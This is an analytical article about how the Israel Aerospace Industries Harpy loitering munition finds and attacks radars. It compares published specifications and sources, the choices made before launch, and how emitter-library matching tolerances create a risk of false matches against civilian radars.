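# How the Israel Aerospace Industries Harpy selects and attacks radar targets without an operator

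## What is Harpy, and how much about it is public?

Harpy is a loitering munition, an expendable aircraft with a built-in warhead that waits over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) developed it in the 1980s to attack the radars of anti-aircraft batteries. This is a form of suppression of enemy air defences, the military term for operations that destroy anti-aircraft radars and missiles or keep them from being used. With most later loitering munitions, an operator watches video and picks the target, but IAI describes no such step for Harpy. Bode and Watts (2023) point out in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* that many people therefore class it as an autonomous weapon system, which is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention.

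Defense Update's *Harpy Air Defense Suppression System* and The Aviationist's *Let’s Talk About The Israel Air Industries Loitering Munitions* (2022) describe a mission roughly as follows. The crew programs the munition on the ground, and a rocket motor launches it from a canister, normally on a truck. The wings unfold, a small piston engine takes over, and Harpy flies along a set of waypoints to its loitering area, the area the crew has programmed it to patrol. It can circle there for hours while its anti-radiation seeker searches for an emitter (any device that transmits radio energy, here almost always a radar). The seeker is a receiver in the nose that detects radar transmissions and steers towards their source without transmitting itself. When it picks up a signal, Harpy compares the signal with its emitter library, a stored list of radar signal descriptions. If the signal matches, Harpy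 dives steeply, homes in on the transmission and detonates its warhead just above the antenna. Neither account describes the crew approving the attack. IAI calls this "fire and forget", meaning that the weapon needs no further input from its crew after launch.

### Why a working radar is easy to find

A radar sends out radio pulses and picks up their echoes from aircraft. The delay gives the distance (an echo that returns after one millisecond comes from about 150 km away), and the direction of the antenna gives the bearing. An air-defence battery typically uses one radar to search the sky and another, or the same one in a different mode, to track a single aircraft closely enough to guide a missile to it. Without the radar, the crew of a long-range battery can barely tell where to aim its missiles.

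The trouble for that crew is that the pulse is also a beacon. *A Survey on Detection, Tracking, and Classification of Aerial Threats* puts this among the basic limitations of radar: *A Survey on Detection, Tracking, and Classification of Aerial Threats* (2022) notes that the energy a radar emits exposes it to detection. General radar engineering explains how lopsided the contest is. The outgoing pulse weakens with the square of the distance. The echo has to spread out all over again on the way back, so it weakens with the fourth power. For a seeker on board an aircraft in the radar's beam, the standard equations give

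$$\frac{P_{\text{seeker}}}{P_{\text{echo}}}=\frac{4\pi R^2 G_s}{G\,\sigma}$$

where $P_{\text{seeker}}$ is the power that the seeker receives, $P_{\text{echo}}$ the power of the echo back at the radar, $R$ the distance, $G$ and $G_s$ the gains of the radar's and the seeker's antennas (how strongly each favours one direction), and $\sigma$ the radar cross-section, a measure of how much the aircraft reflects. Take round numbers, which are not data on Harpy: 50 km, a radar gain of 1,000, a seeker gain of 1 and a cross-section of one square metre. The seeker then receives about 30 million times as much power as the radar gets back. Most of the time the beam points elsewhere and the seeker has only leakage from the side of the antenna to work with, but if the leakage is a thousand times weaker than the beam, the advantage is still around 30,000. The radar recovers part of this, because its designers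 matched the receiver to its own pulse and it can add up many echoes. It does not usually recover all of it.

Harpy's altitude also limits how far away it can detect a radar, because hills and the curve of the earth block these signals. At 15,000 ft, the maximum altitude that The Aviationist gives for Harpy, the line of sight to a radar on flat ground is about 280 km. This is a geometrical limit, and nobody has published the seeker's range.

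For decades, air forces have attacked radars with missiles that home on their signals. The best known is the American HARM (High-speed Anti-Radiation Missile), which a fighter aircraft carries to the area and fires. Radar crews responded by switching the radar on for perhaps a few seconds, then off again before the aircraft could fix its position and launch, as StrategyPage's *Air Weapons* (2016) describes. This practice still shapes air defence, according to Breaking Defense's *Palladyne AI partners with IAI to bring Israeli Harpy, Harop drones* (2026). A crew cannot see aircraft with its radar off, but this is tolerable when the fighter must soon turn for home.

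Switching off the radar is much less effective against a weapon that stays overhead. Palladyne AI is the American company that IAI licensed in June 2026 to build Harpy in the United States. Its chief executive, Ben Wolff, pitched Harpy to Breaking Defense as a weapon that can stay in the air for up to nine hours until a radar comes on. During that time, a battery must either transmit and risk an attack or keep silent and be unable to guide its missiles, so the attacking air force gains something either way. The attacker also doesn't need to know where the radar is. A conventional missile flies to a known position, whereas a loitering munition, as The Aviationist explains, needs only an area where targets may appear. IAI makes this a main selling point, advertising that Harpy can be launched "without prior intelligence on the target’s location".

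Wolff was selling something, so the claim that Harpy can catch radars in their few seconds of transmission deserves some caution. It is easier to believe that Harpy can detect such a brief transmission than that it can hit the source. At 225 knots, the top speed reported in The Aviationist, Harpy needs more than 40 seconds to cover 5 km. A dive may be faster, but a radar that transmits for five seconds and then stays off will usually have gone silent before Harpy arrives, unless Harpy is already very close.

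### The versions and their figures

Defense Update's *IAI Introduces New Loitering Weapons for Anti-Radiation, Precision strike* (2016) reports that the original Harpy entered service in the early 1990s. IAI showed the Harpy NG (New Generation) at the Singapore Airshow in February 2016. It has a new seeker that also covers lower frequencies, and it uses the airframe of the Harop. The Harop is a sister weapon that carries a camera instead of the anti-radiation seeker and leaves the choice of target to an operator. AIN's *New Loitering Munitions Feature in Growing IAI Portfolio* (2016) also reported the new seeker and airframe. IAI promised longer loitering, more range and a higher ceiling, but gave no figures.

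The Mini Harpy followed in 2019. IAI (2019) presented it as a small electric munition with both an anti-radiation seeker and a camera, and said an operator can call it off up to the last moment. Despite the shared name, it differs from Harpy in its provision for human control.

IAI publishes specifications for the Mini Harpy but gives none for the full-size weapon on its current product page or in its latest brochure, *HARPY* (2025). Figures for the two larger versions therefore come from a Flight International report of about 2000, the survey *Loitering Munitions* (2017) from Bard College's Center for the Study of the Drone, the trade press, and a sales table from the licensee, Palladyne AI. The table below uses IAI's launch announcement and current brochure, *MINI HARPY* (2025), for the Mini Harpy.

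| Version | Source and date | Size and weight | Warhead | Range | Endurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Flight International, about 2000 | not given | not given | loiters about 400 km from launch point | 2 h of loitering |
| Original | Defense Update, undated, 2005 or later | 2.1 m long, 2.7 m span, 135 kg | not given | not given | "several hours" over the target area |
| Original | StrategyPage, 2016 | 130 kg | 23 kg | not given | 6 h |
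| Original | Center for the Study of the Drone, 2017 | 2.1 m long, 135 kg | 32 kg | 400 km | 2 h |
| Harpy NG | Defense Update, 2016 | Harop airframe | 15 kg | "extended" | about 6 h of loitering |
| Harpy NG | Center for the Study of the Drone, 2017 | 2.1 m long, 160 kg | 15 kg | not given | 9 h |
| "Harpy", version not stated | Palladyne AI, 2026 | not given | 16–32 kg | 200–1,000 km | 6–9 h |
| Mini Harpy | IAI, 2019 | 45 kg | about 8 kg | 100 km | 2 h |
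| Mini Harpy | IAI, 2025 | 50 kg | 7 kg | 100 km | 1 h |

Some of these conflicts look like copying errors. Defense Update gives the original Harpy a length of 2.1 m and a wingspan of 2.7 m. Other accounts reverse the two numbers, and the wingspan of "not quite seven feet" (about 2.1 m) in Breaking Defense fits the reversed version. *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* (Watts and Bode, 2023) gives a third figure, 2.41 m, and a weight of 114 kg, both from a US Army equipment guide. The Bard survey lists the Harpy NG at 2.1 m and the Harop at 2.5 m, although IAI uses the same airframe for both. Different sensors might change the length of the nose slightly, but 40 cm seems too much for that.

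Sources disagree about the Harpy's endurance partly because they count different things. Flight International's two hours refers to loitering at a point some 400 km from the launcher. At 185 km/h, which StrategyPage gives as the original's top speed, the trip out takes over two hours, so the whole flight lasts more than four. StrategyPage's figure of six hours in the air for the original is compatible with that. The Bard survey lists "2 hr" under endurance and "400 km" under range, which are probably the Flight International figures without the explanation, though the survey's table does not show how they were derived.

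If the nine-hour figure is correct at all, it applies to the newer airframe. But Defense Update gives about six hours for the Harpy NG, and The Aviationist gives nine hours as the Harop's loiter time. Watts and Bode list 9 hours and 200 km for "Harpy" without naming a version, citing IAI's product page as of January 2023. IAI's current page has neither figure. The 200 km figure is odd for a weapon that can supposedly loiter twice as far away. It matches the range The Aviationist gives for the Harop's radio link, though that may be a coincidence.

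The conflicting warhead figures can't be reconciled in the same way. Sources give the original Harpy's warhead as 32 kg, 23 kg or 15 kg, and the lowest figure comes from Defense Update's statement that the NG kept its predecessor's 15 kg charge. StrategyPage gives a top speed of 185 km/h and The Aviationist gives 225 knots (about 417 km/h), though the second figure probably describes the newer model.

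Sources differ on how long Harpy has been in service. In its October 2025 brochure, IAI claims "over 40 Years of field operational experience", which would put Harpy in the field before October 1985. Other histories date the first test to 1989, the Bard survey gives 1990 as the year of introduction, and Defense Update gives the early 1990s. IAI may be counting from the start of development. In January 2022, The Aviationist credited the company with more than 35 years in the loitering munition business, which suggests about the same starting date. Field experience doesn't include development, however, and by the other sources' dates it would be nearer 35 years in 2025.

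Even IAI's own specifications vary. The company has given the Mini Harpy's endurance as two hours (2019), one hour (the 2025 brochure) and "at least 80 minutes" (its product page). The munition gained 5 kg over that time, and perhaps one figure includes the transit and another does not. For the full-size Harpy, it seems safest to treat every number as approximate. The weapon weighs somewhat over 100 kg, carries a warhead in the tens of kilograms, and can fly some hundreds of kilometres and then patrol for hours.

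### Which sources to trust, and for what

IAI's brochure and product page come first among the sources because only IAI and the armed forces that use Harpy have direct knowledge of it. Both are short advertisements. They show what the company is willing to promise in public, for instance that the weapon is "fully autonomous", but they are poor evidence of how well it performs.

The next source is a 2022 Aviationist article by Stefano D'Urso, who thanked IAI for its help and said that care had been taken not to compromise sensitive information. The article describes in detail how a mission unfolds and how signals are compared. It is close to a longer version of IAI's own account, with the omissions IAI wanted.

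Defense Update's description is the fullest, covering planning, testing before launch, patrol and dive. However, it is undated and does not name its informants. The latest event in it is from October 2005, so its information about the "current version" is about twenty years old.

Flight International reported on Harpy while armies were buying it, so its reports, though brief, are valuable evidence of what people believed at the time. They contradict both Defense Update and The Aviationist on one important point, whether Harpy can still hit a radar that has switched off.

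The academic surveys come after these sources because they are largely built from them. Watts and Bode cite IAI's page, The Aviationist, Defense Update and Flight International in their Harpy entry, so their catalogue's agreement with those sources is not independent confirmation. They write that they have neither used the weapons nor observed their testing, and they ask readers to treat the entries as "more of an indicative rather than definite description". The Bard survey needs similar care. It describes a munition shot down in April 2016 as resembling a Harop, and a photo caption labels the second munition lost that month a Harpy.

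StrategyPage is the least reliable of these sources. It says the original Harpy has onboard cameras that let an operator steer it to a target that is not transmitting, but no more reliable source supports this. The most likely explanation is that StrategyPage confused the Harpy with the Harop.

The public record is firmest where IAI, The Aviationist and Defense Update all describe the same step. Even there, their agreement does not amount to three independent confirmations, since all three accounts may well originate with the company.

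### What is not public

No source describes which radars are in any emitter library, how many there are, or how much detail is stored about them. No source gives the matching rules either. An incoming signal never fits a stored description perfectly, so someone has had to set a tolerance. That tolerance largely determines how often Harpy makes a false match, meaning that it mistakes the signal of a radar nobody meant to attack for one in the library. IAI has released no test results that would let an outsider estimate how often this happens. In its brochure, IAI claims "unmatched mission success in combat" but doesn't give the number of launches, hits or misses.

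Most of this secrecy has an obvious military reason, because an enemy who knew the entries and the tolerances could alter its radars' signals until they no longer matched. But the secrecy covers safeguards as well as weaknesses, so the absence of a published check against civilian radars does not show whether IAI included one.

The last large gap in the public record is user doctrine. Armies that own Harpy have not published who approves a library, how close a loitering area may be to an airport or a border, or under what rules of engagement a commander may launch. Watts and Bode warn that, without those rules, outsiders can learn little about practice from a technical capability. It is also unclear whether any army has used Harpy as IAI advertises. Citing the International Committee of the Red Cross, Bode and Watts note that whether systems of this kind have been fielded in an autonomous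 mode "remains unclear".

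## What do people set before launch?

Harpy is a "fire and forget" weapon, so people must program everything they want it to do, or not do, before the rocket motor fires. Defense Update gives the fullest account of this preparation. Planners work in the battery's ground control centre, which is the same kind of shelter that the Harop uses, according to The Aviationist. They can plan a Harpy mission on its own or coordinate it with other crewed or uncrewed aircraft. They then program each munition with waypoints, a patrol area and an area where it will destroy itself if it has found no radar.

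Defense Update mentions both continuous operations and support for a strike of limited length. In a strike, Harpy presumably has to be on patrol before the strike aircraft arrive, since their approach may make the enemy switch on its radars.

The Harpy NG apparently allows more elaborate programs. Ynetnews' *The missile that looks like a UAV* reports that an operator can give it several attack scenarios, so that if the primary target is missing it attacks a secondary one or crashes in a set area. Watts and Bode repeat this, but they cite Ynetnews, so there is only one source. It is unclear whether "target" here means a type of radar or a particular radar at a known site. The second would be a different way of using Harpy from the one IAI advertises.

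Harpy is stored in a sealed canister that is also its launcher. The crew can fuel or drain it there, and built-in tests run periodically. Just before launch, the crew checks the seeker with a radar simulator, which is generally a device that produces an artificial radar signal. If the seeker reacts, the receiver works. If the signal imitates a library entry, the test may also show that the comparison with the library works, although Defense Update doesn't describe the signals. The test can't show that the library contains the right radars, so a munition whose library listed a civilian radar as hostile would still pass.

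### The battery and its patrol areas

A full battery has three trucks with 18 munitions each, 54 in all, plus a ground control station and logistical support. Flight International gave the same numbers when South Korea deployed its first Harpys. Yang also reports 18 per South Korean launch vehicle in *Developing Drones That Self-Destruct to Detect North Korean Radar*. For the Harpy NG, Ynetnews gives only 12 per launcher, or 36 for a battery of three. The NG is heavier and has a different airframe, which may be why fewer fit.

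Few armies could often afford to launch 54 Harpys at once. Flight International reports that South Korea bought 100 in 1997 for about $50 million, or $500,000 each if the price covered nothing else. Loading two batteries takes 108.

Planners must also choose between covering more ground and covering less ground for longer. Flight International gives a loitering time of two hours per munition. If none finds a target, a battery could keep one munition over a single area for 108 hours, or one over each of nine areas for 12 hours.

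According to Defense Update, several munitions can cover an area without overlapping or interfering with one another. Military Periscope's *Harpy lethal UAV* has almost the same sentence, so the two probably share an origin, and neither explains how this works. No source describes a radio link between munitions. The most likely explanation is that planners divide the area on a map and give each munition its own part, perhaps with different altitudes where routes cross.

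This would keep the aircraft apart but would not necessarily stop two from attacking the same radar. A radar near the edge of one patrol area is also close to the next, and both aircraft could dive on it unless something in their programs prevents this. An air force might not mind, since the second aircraft could hit the radar if the first missed.

### What each choice fixes

In the table below, "documented" means that a manufacturer or press account describes the choice.

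| Human choice | What it fixes | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to attack at all | Commits the munition to search and, if it finds a match, to attack | Inferred from "fire and forget"; nobody has published who gives the order |
| Which radar types count as targets | The signals that can start a dive | Stored library documented by Defense Update and The Aviationist; selecting entries for one mission is inferred |
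| Priority among them | Which radar it attacks if several transmit | Primary and secondary targets documented for the NG by Ynetnews; advance ranking inferred for the original |
| Where | The route, the patrol area and the self-destruct area | Documented by Defense Update |
| When | Arrival over the area, and so which radars may be on the air | Coordination with other aircraft documented by Defense Update; a programmed start time for attacks is inferred |
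| For how long | When it gives up and leaves to destroy itself | Inferred; fuel sets the upper limit |
| How many munitions | How many radars the battery can attack, and how long it can keep up the patrol | Up to 54 documented by Defense Update and Flight International |

The inference that people set the Harpy's priorities before launch comes from a version that IAI was still developing. In an earlier report, Flight International described a planned Harpy with a data link, a radio connection through which a ground station or an aircraft would set its priorities in flight. If the data link was an addition, the basic Harpy must already have its priorities at launch. Defense Update describes Harpy as prioritising threats after it compares a signal with the library, but someone must have written the rule it uses to do this.

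The patrol area determines where Harpy flies, but it may not limit where Harpy can attack. In an older description, Defense Update says Harpy attacks any hostile radar "in its vicinity". In its 2016 report on the NG, Defense Update says the munition attacks only emitters in its assigned area of responsibility, which sounds more like a boundary.

To enforce a boundary, Harpy would have to estimate a radar's position, but a seeker that only receives signals measures direction much more easily than distance. One method in general radar engineering estimates distance from the seeker's height and the radar's angle below the horizon. If the seeker is 3,000 m above flat ground, a radar 5 degrees below the horizon is about 34 km away. If the angle is off by up to one degree, the radar could be anywhere from 29 to 43 km away. Harpy could improve the estimate by taking more bearings as it flies, but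 no source describes it doing so. A planner who drew the boundary close to a town or a border would be relying on the accuracy of this estimate.

### Who writes the emitter library?

IAI doesn't say in its brochure or on its product page who writes the library, whether the army that bought Harpy can edit it, or how often it is updated. The Aviationist calls it a "preprogrammed database of known air defense systems" without naming the programmer. Ynetnews writes that the operator can program the NG in advance, but this refers to attack scenarios, and a crew could choose between those without access to the signal descriptions.

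Users have depended on IAI for other kinds of support. Yang reports that the company asked South Korea for 25 billion won for ten years of logistics support from 2019, and that the air force effectively gave up on it as a result. China appears to have sent Harpy components back to Israel in 2004. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *The U.S. Factor in Israel's Military Relations with China*, Washington came to believe they were sent for an upgrade, not routine overhaul. Neither account mentions the library. South Korea's library may have been out of date for years if the support it declined included updates, but its air force may equally well write its own.

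Users may have some control over the seeker's library of radar signals. India and South Korea face different radars, and both would be reluctant to give a foreign company their recordings of a neighbour's signals. But users who can edit the library would also learn more about how the seeker works, which IAI may prefer to keep secret.

The U.S. Air Force's *Electronic Warfare Integrated Reprogramming* (1994) offers a comparison, though it covers other electronic warfare equipment and not Harpy. It describes several groups of people handling the data between the recording of a signal and the loading of a file. Intelligence staff maintained a worldwide database of emitters. Reprogramming centres used it to prepare data for particular equipment, and a higher command had to approve the change before units loaded it. The centres worked on emergency changes around the clock. The goal for urgent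 changes was ten days, and routine changes waited for the next scheduled update.

The U.S. Army's *Army Reprogramming Analysis Team* describes a similar division of labour. The Defense Intelligence Agency tells the team which threats to expect, and other centres supply the signal characteristics.

Foreign buyers of equipment that the U.S. Air Force also used normally received their data from an American centre. If Israel follows the same practice, the people who decide what counts as a hostile radar may be in a different country from the crew that launches the munition. "The operator programs Harpy" could therefore mean anything from writing the library to loading a file that somebody else has prepared.

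### What the crew has to know

Harpy can select a radar by its signal only if someone has described that signal beforehand. IAI claims that Harpy needs no prior intelligence on the target's location, but the crew, or whoever prepares its data, still has to know which types of radar to expect and how they transmit.

Peacetime recordings may not include every signal a radar will use in war, because armed forces keep some settings, called wartime reserve modes, off the air until then so that nobody can record them. The U.S. Air Force instruction assigned an intelligence centre to predict these modes. A Harpy user has the same problem, and might have to choose between a narrow description that misses the new signals and a broad one that also matches other radars.

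The crew must also know what else transmits in the area, including civilian, neutral and friendly radars. This probably became harder with the NG, because IAI intended its lower-frequency coverage to include all types of air-defence radar. Planners can list more kinds of target but must also check for more kinds of other emitter, because civilian radars use some of the lower bands too.

### An invented plan for one patrol area

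Suppose friendly aircraft will cross a defended coast between 03:30 and 05:00. The battery sends four Harpys, each with its own patrol area. The plan below is for one of them. Every value in this example is invented. Coordinates are kilometres east and north of the launcher, and the munition flies at 160 km/h and an altitude of 3,000 m.

| Item | Setting |
|---|---|
| Launch | 02:15 from (0, 0) |
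| Waypoints | (30, 40), then (30, 100), then into the patrol area at (70, 130) |
| Patrol area | Rectangle from (70, 130) to (100, 150), 30 km by 20 km |
| Patrol time | 03:15 to 05:15 |
| First priority | Type A, a radar that guides medium-range missiles |
| Second priority | Type B, the search radar of the same batteries |
| Not permitted | Type C, a coastal radar that both the enemy navy and a civilian port use |
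| If it finds no target | Leave at (100, 150) and self-destruct over open sea at (130, 190), about 05:35 |

The route to the patrol area is 160 km long and takes an hour. With two hours on patrol and another 50 km to the self-destruct area, the whole flight lasts about three hours and twenty minutes. This is well within the range and endurance that Flight International reported for the original Harpy.

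At 02:15, the planner does not know whether there is a Type A or Type B radar in the rectangle. If there is one, its crew may keep it off all night or use a mode that the library does not cover. A mobile battery may also have parked beside a block of flats since the last reconnaissance photograph, and Harpy has no camera to detect the flats. By the end of the patrol, the planner's information will be at least three hours old.

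Leaving out Type C protects the port only if the port's radar signal doesn't match the library entries for the other two types. If the tolerance for Type B is wide enough, a Type C signal may match that entry. A planner who did not write the library may be unable to check this.

The planner also does not know every radar that the seeker may pick up. From 3,000 m, the line of sight to a radar on flat ground is about 225 km, which covers an area more than 250 times the size of the rectangle. The launch site is 164 km from the middle of the patrol area, so the battery's own side may have radars within the seeker's line of sight. Many signals will be too weak to detect or will not match the library. But if one does match and the program sets no boundary on attacks, the Harpy can attack the radar that sent it, even outside the rectangle.

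## How does Harpy recognise a radar it may attack?

According to Defense Update, Harpy's seeker constantly searches for hostile radars, both along and across the flight track. It compares a suspicious signal with the emitter library, ranks the threat and attacks if it verifies the target. The Aviationist also says that Harpy compares the target's "signature" with the library and dives once it has confirmed the target, but doesn't mention ranking.

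Neither outlet explains what a signature consists of, or what "verified" and "confirmed" add to the comparison. The words may mean that Harpy makes a second check, such as measuring the signal again when the radar's beam next comes round, or only that the comparison found a match. In its 2025 brochure, *HARPY Anti-Radiation Loitering Munition*, IAI writes only that Harpy "identifies" a radar before it "acquires" and attacks it.

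Harpy's matching rules are secret, but engineers have published textbooks and papers on the general method. Warning receivers on ships and aircraft have done a similar job for decades. Harpy probably works like these receivers, but this is an inference, and its design may differ at any step.

### How radar recognition generally works

The U.S. Navy's *Electronic Warfare and Radar Systems Engineering Handbook* (Naval Air Warfare Center Weapons Division, 1997) divides signal sorting into detecting signals, measuring them, sorting them by source, identifying the radars and notifying an operator. The engineering website RF Cafe reprints the chapter. At the last step, a warning receiver displays a symbol on an operator's screen, whereas Harpy starts an attack.

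The receiver first measures each pulse separately. It records the carrier frequency (the frequency of the radio wave inside the pulse), the pulse width (how long the pulse lasts), the strength, the direction and the time of arrival. Engineers call this record a pulse descriptor word. A radar that sends a pulse every millisecond produces a thousand records per second, so a seeker within range of twenty of these radars may have to process 20,000 per second.

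Other features appear only over a series of pulses. The most useful is the pulse repetition interval, the time between successive pulses. *Towards Radar Emitter Recognition in Changing Environments with Domain Generalization* (2023) calls it the principal parameter for recognising radars and treats the other measurements as supporting ones. The interval is useful partly because it is a clue to the radar's job. *A Survey on Detection, Tracking, and Classification of Aerial Threats* explains that it is directly related to the greatest distance a radar can measure without ambiguity. If an echo returns after the next pulse has left, the radar may take it for the echo of a much closer aircraft. An interval of one millisecond allows about 150 km, which suits a search radar, while an interval of 0.1 milliseconds allows only 15 km.

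The receiver can also determine the scan pattern, meaning how the radar moves its beam, from the way the signal grows and fades. If a search radar has a beam 1.5 degrees wide and turns once every six seconds, the beam sweeps across the seeker for 25 milliseconds, long enough for about 25 pulses at one-millisecond intervals. It then points elsewhere for nearly six seconds. A radar tracking a single aircraft keeps its beam on that aircraft, so its signal doesn't come and go this way.

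The receiver has to separate the radars' pulses, a step called deinterleaving, before it can measure each radar's pulse interval, because all the pulses arrive in one stream. Suppose one radar sends a pulse every 1,000 microseconds and another every 700, starting 250 microseconds later. The first nine pulses reach the seeker at 0, 250, 950, 1,000, 1,650, 2,000, 2,350, 3,000 and 3,050 microseconds. The gaps between them are 250, 700, 50, 650, 350, 350, 650 and 50. Only one of the eight gaps matches the interval of either radar. If the two radars use different carrier frequencies, the software can group the pulses by frequency first, and the gaps within each group are then constant.

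This is harder when a radar changes its frequency from pulse to pulse. *Deinterleaving RADAR emitters with optimal transport distances* (2023) lists frequency, pulse width, level, direction and the pattern of intervals as the features that describe a class of emitter, and notes that some emitters keep to one frequency while others vary both frequency and interval. Direction is especially helpful for sorting because a radar can change frequency within a millisecond but can't change position that quickly. However, an air-defence battery may well park its search radar and its guidance radar only 300 m apart. From 30 km away, their directions differ by about 0.6 degrees, and a receiver with an error of one degree can't reliably separate them.

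Once the software has sorted the pulses, it compares each train with the library. In the simplest design, a library entry is a list of permitted ranges, and a train matches if every measurement falls inside its range. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) surveyed autonomy in weapons in 2017 and found that target recognition software had relied on this kind of pattern matching since the 1970s. If several targets match, the software chooses between them by strict criteria people set in advance. This description fits what Defense Update and The Aviationist report about Harpy, although neither gives enough detail to confirm it.

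A library like this identifies a radar's type but can't distinguish between two radars of the same model, even if they belong to different countries. Some receivers also try to identify individual radars by the small irregularities that each transmitter adds to its pulses. The electronics company D-TA Systems advertises both library matching and this "specific emitter identification" for its MFEL-1000 receiver. The irregularities can be hard to isolate, however, because the receiver adds some of its own and the transmitter's may change with temperature. To help researchers with these problems, White, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *BladeSEI*, recorded radar pulses from 12 transmitters on four receiver channels, repeated the session the next day, and then made further recordings after changing the transmitters' temperature.

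No source says Harpy can recognise a particular radar. This ability would also fit poorly with IAI's main selling point, since somebody would have to record that radar's signal before the munition could recognise it.

### Frequency coverage

Harpy's seeker is commonly reported to cover 2–18 GHz in the original and 0.8–18 GHz in the Harpy NG. These figures appear to come from Flight International's report from the 2016 Singapore Airshow. Other accounts of the show give no numbers. IAI announced an extension to "much lower frequencies", and AIN and Ynetnews reported it in similar terms. Defense Update added that the change was made because modern radars for finding targets and guiding missiles had been moving to lower bands. IAI may well have given the figures to Flight International's reporter, but they are not in its announcement, on its product page or in its brochure, where it claims only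 "wide RF coverage".

The extension adds 1.2 GHz to the seeker's original 16 GHz span. It covers the band between 1 and 2 GHz, where long-range search radars often work and the original seeker would have missed them. IAI wrote in 2016 that the new seeker would deal with "all types of air defence radars". This can't be literally true if the lower limit is 0.8 GHz, because some search radars, such as the Soviet-designed P-18, transmit at around 0.15 GHz.

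Coverage determines which signals the seeker can receive, but Harpy's ability to tell two of them apart depends on how precisely it measures them and how narrowly the library describes them. Manufacturers of other receivers publish coverage and measurement accuracy as separate figures. L3Harris (2025) lists one of its receivers with a typical coverage of 0.5–18 GHz and a frequency accuracy better than 100 kHz for pulses longer than 100 nanoseconds. A receiver with the same coverage and an accuracy of 10 MHz could pick up the same radars but would be a hundred times worse at separating them by frequency. Only the coverage figure is public for Harpy.

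Some receivers also can't receive their whole frequency range at once. The MFEL-1000 covers 0.5–18 GHz but takes in at most 500 MHz at a time, or 1 GHz with an option from D-TA Systems. At 500 MHz, it needs 35 steps to cover the range. If it spent 50 milliseconds on each step, it would return to a given frequency every 1.75 seconds and could easily miss the 25 milliseconds in which a rotating beam sweeps past. The L3Harris receiver typically takes in everything from 2 to 18 GHz at once, which avoids this problem. It isn't known which design Harpy's seeker resembles, which matters because IAI's licensee markets the weapon as able to catch radars that transmit only briefly.

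### A worked example with two library entries

Suppose the library contains two search radars and the seeker receives one signal. The values are invented, and a real entry would probably contain more than three measurements.

| Measurement | Received signal | Entry 1 | Difference from Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Difference from Entry 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier frequency | 2,910 MHz | 2,900 MHz | 0.3% | 3,000 MHz | 3.0% |
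| Pulse width | 9.95 µs | 10.0 µs | 0.5% | 10.3 µs | 3.4% |
| Pulse repetition interval | 1,004 µs | 1,000 µs | 0.4% | 1,040 µs | 3.5% |

With a tolerance of 1%, the signal matches Entry 1 because all three differences are below 1%. It doesn't match Entry 2 on any measurement, though one mismatch would have been enough to rule it out.

If the tolerance is widened to 5%, entry 2 accepts carrier frequencies from 2,850 to 3,150 MHz, pulse widths from about 9.8 to 10.8 microseconds, and intervals from 988 to 1,092 microseconds. The previously rejected signal falls inside all three ranges, so it now matches, even though the radar and the seeker have not changed.

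The signal now matches both entries, and the software needs a rule to choose between them. If both radars are targets, a wrong choice hardly matters, because Harpy attacks either way. A misidentification is serious if the planners have left Entry 1 out of the library, for example because a neutral country's ships carry that radar. With a tolerance of 1%, Harpy finds no match and flies on, but with 5% it identifies the ship's radar as Entry 2 and dives on the ship.

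The effect grows with the number of measurements. Each range becomes five times as wide, so with three measurements the set of signals that count as Entry 2 becomes 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 times as large. The number of false matches could increase by more or less than that, depending on which radars are nearby, because real radars cluster in certain bands.

Even a tolerance of 1% is much wider than a good receiver's measurement error. At 3 GHz it allows 30 MHz in either direction, which is 300 times the error that L3Harris quotes. Designers can't make the tolerance very narrow, because the radars vary too.

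### Why radars that vary their signals force a trade

An older radar might send identical pulses at identical intervals. Many modern radars vary their signals, often for reasons other than hiding. Switching between several intervals helps a radar determine whether an echo comes from the latest pulse or an earlier one, and changing frequency makes the radar harder to jam. The *Survey* mentions radars that send pulses at random intervals, and others that continually adjust their signals based on the echoes they receive.

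*Towards Radar Emitter Recognition in Changing Environments with Domain Generalization* distinguishes six basic patterns. The interval may be:

- constant
- jittered, so that it varies at random around an average
- sliding, so that it grows or shrinks steadily and then jumps back
- wobulated, so that it rises and falls smoothly
- staggered, so that the radar repeats a fixed cycle of different intervals
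- "dwell and switch", where the radar keeps one interval for a group of pulses and then changes to another

A library entry that lists a single pulse interval matches only a radar whose interval is constant. To match a jittered radar, the entry needs a range wide enough to cover the jitter, and that range also matches any steady radar whose interval falls within it. Likewise, an entry that accepts every pulse from a radar hopping between 2,900 and 3,100 MHz also accepts, on frequency alone, every other radar operating in that band.

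A simple model shows how large this drawback can be. In this model, the measurements of a genuine target scatter around the stored values in a bell curve, and the three measurements vary independently. The standard deviation, the usual measure of scatter, is 1% of the stored value for a steady radar and 2.5% for a variable one. These percentages are also invented.

| Tolerance | Chance that the steady radar matches | Chance that the variable radar matches | Size of the set of matching signals (1% tolerance = 1) |
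|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 32% | 3% | 1 |
| 2% | 87% | 19% | 8 |
| 3% | 99% | 46% | 27 |
| 5% | over 99.9% | 87% | 125 |

For the steady radar, a tolerance of 2% or 3% is enough. Raising it from 3% to 5% adds almost no hits but makes the set of matching signals more than four times as large. The variable radar needs a tolerance of 5% to reach the 87% hit rate that the steady radar reaches at 2%, and raising the tolerance from 2% to 5% makes the set about 16 times as large. If the designers keep the tolerance at 2% to avoid false matches, Harpy will fail to recognise the variable radar on four out of five attempts. A long patrol may give Harpy several attempts to recognise it, but each further attempt is also another chance for some other radar to match by accident.

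Describing how a signal varies can ease this trade-off. For example, an entry could require the signal to hop between frequencies within the 2,900 to 3,100 MHz band, rather than accept any signal in that band. A radar that stays on one frequency would then not match. A radar with staggered pulse intervals may even be easier to recognise than one with a constant interval, because few other radars are likely to share the same cycle of intervals.

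But the seeker needs enough pulses to detect a repeating pattern. In the 25 pulses of a single sweep, a cycle of eight intervals occurs three times, which might be enough if no pulses are missing. A cycle of twenty intervals would fit only once, and random jitter has no cycle to detect.

A detailed description also doesn't help Harpy recognise wartime reserve modes, which nobody can record in peacetime. *Improving the Capabilities of Cognitive Radar & EW Systems*, from the test equipment maker Rohde & Schwarz, discusses the problem that these modes, and radars that change modes often, pose for fixed threat libraries. The company sells equipment in this field, so it has an interest in making the problem sound serious, but any fixed library has this weakness. An air force that worries about such modes will be tempted to widen its tolerances, especially if a missed radar could guide a missile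 to one of its pilots.

### Does Harpy use machine learning?

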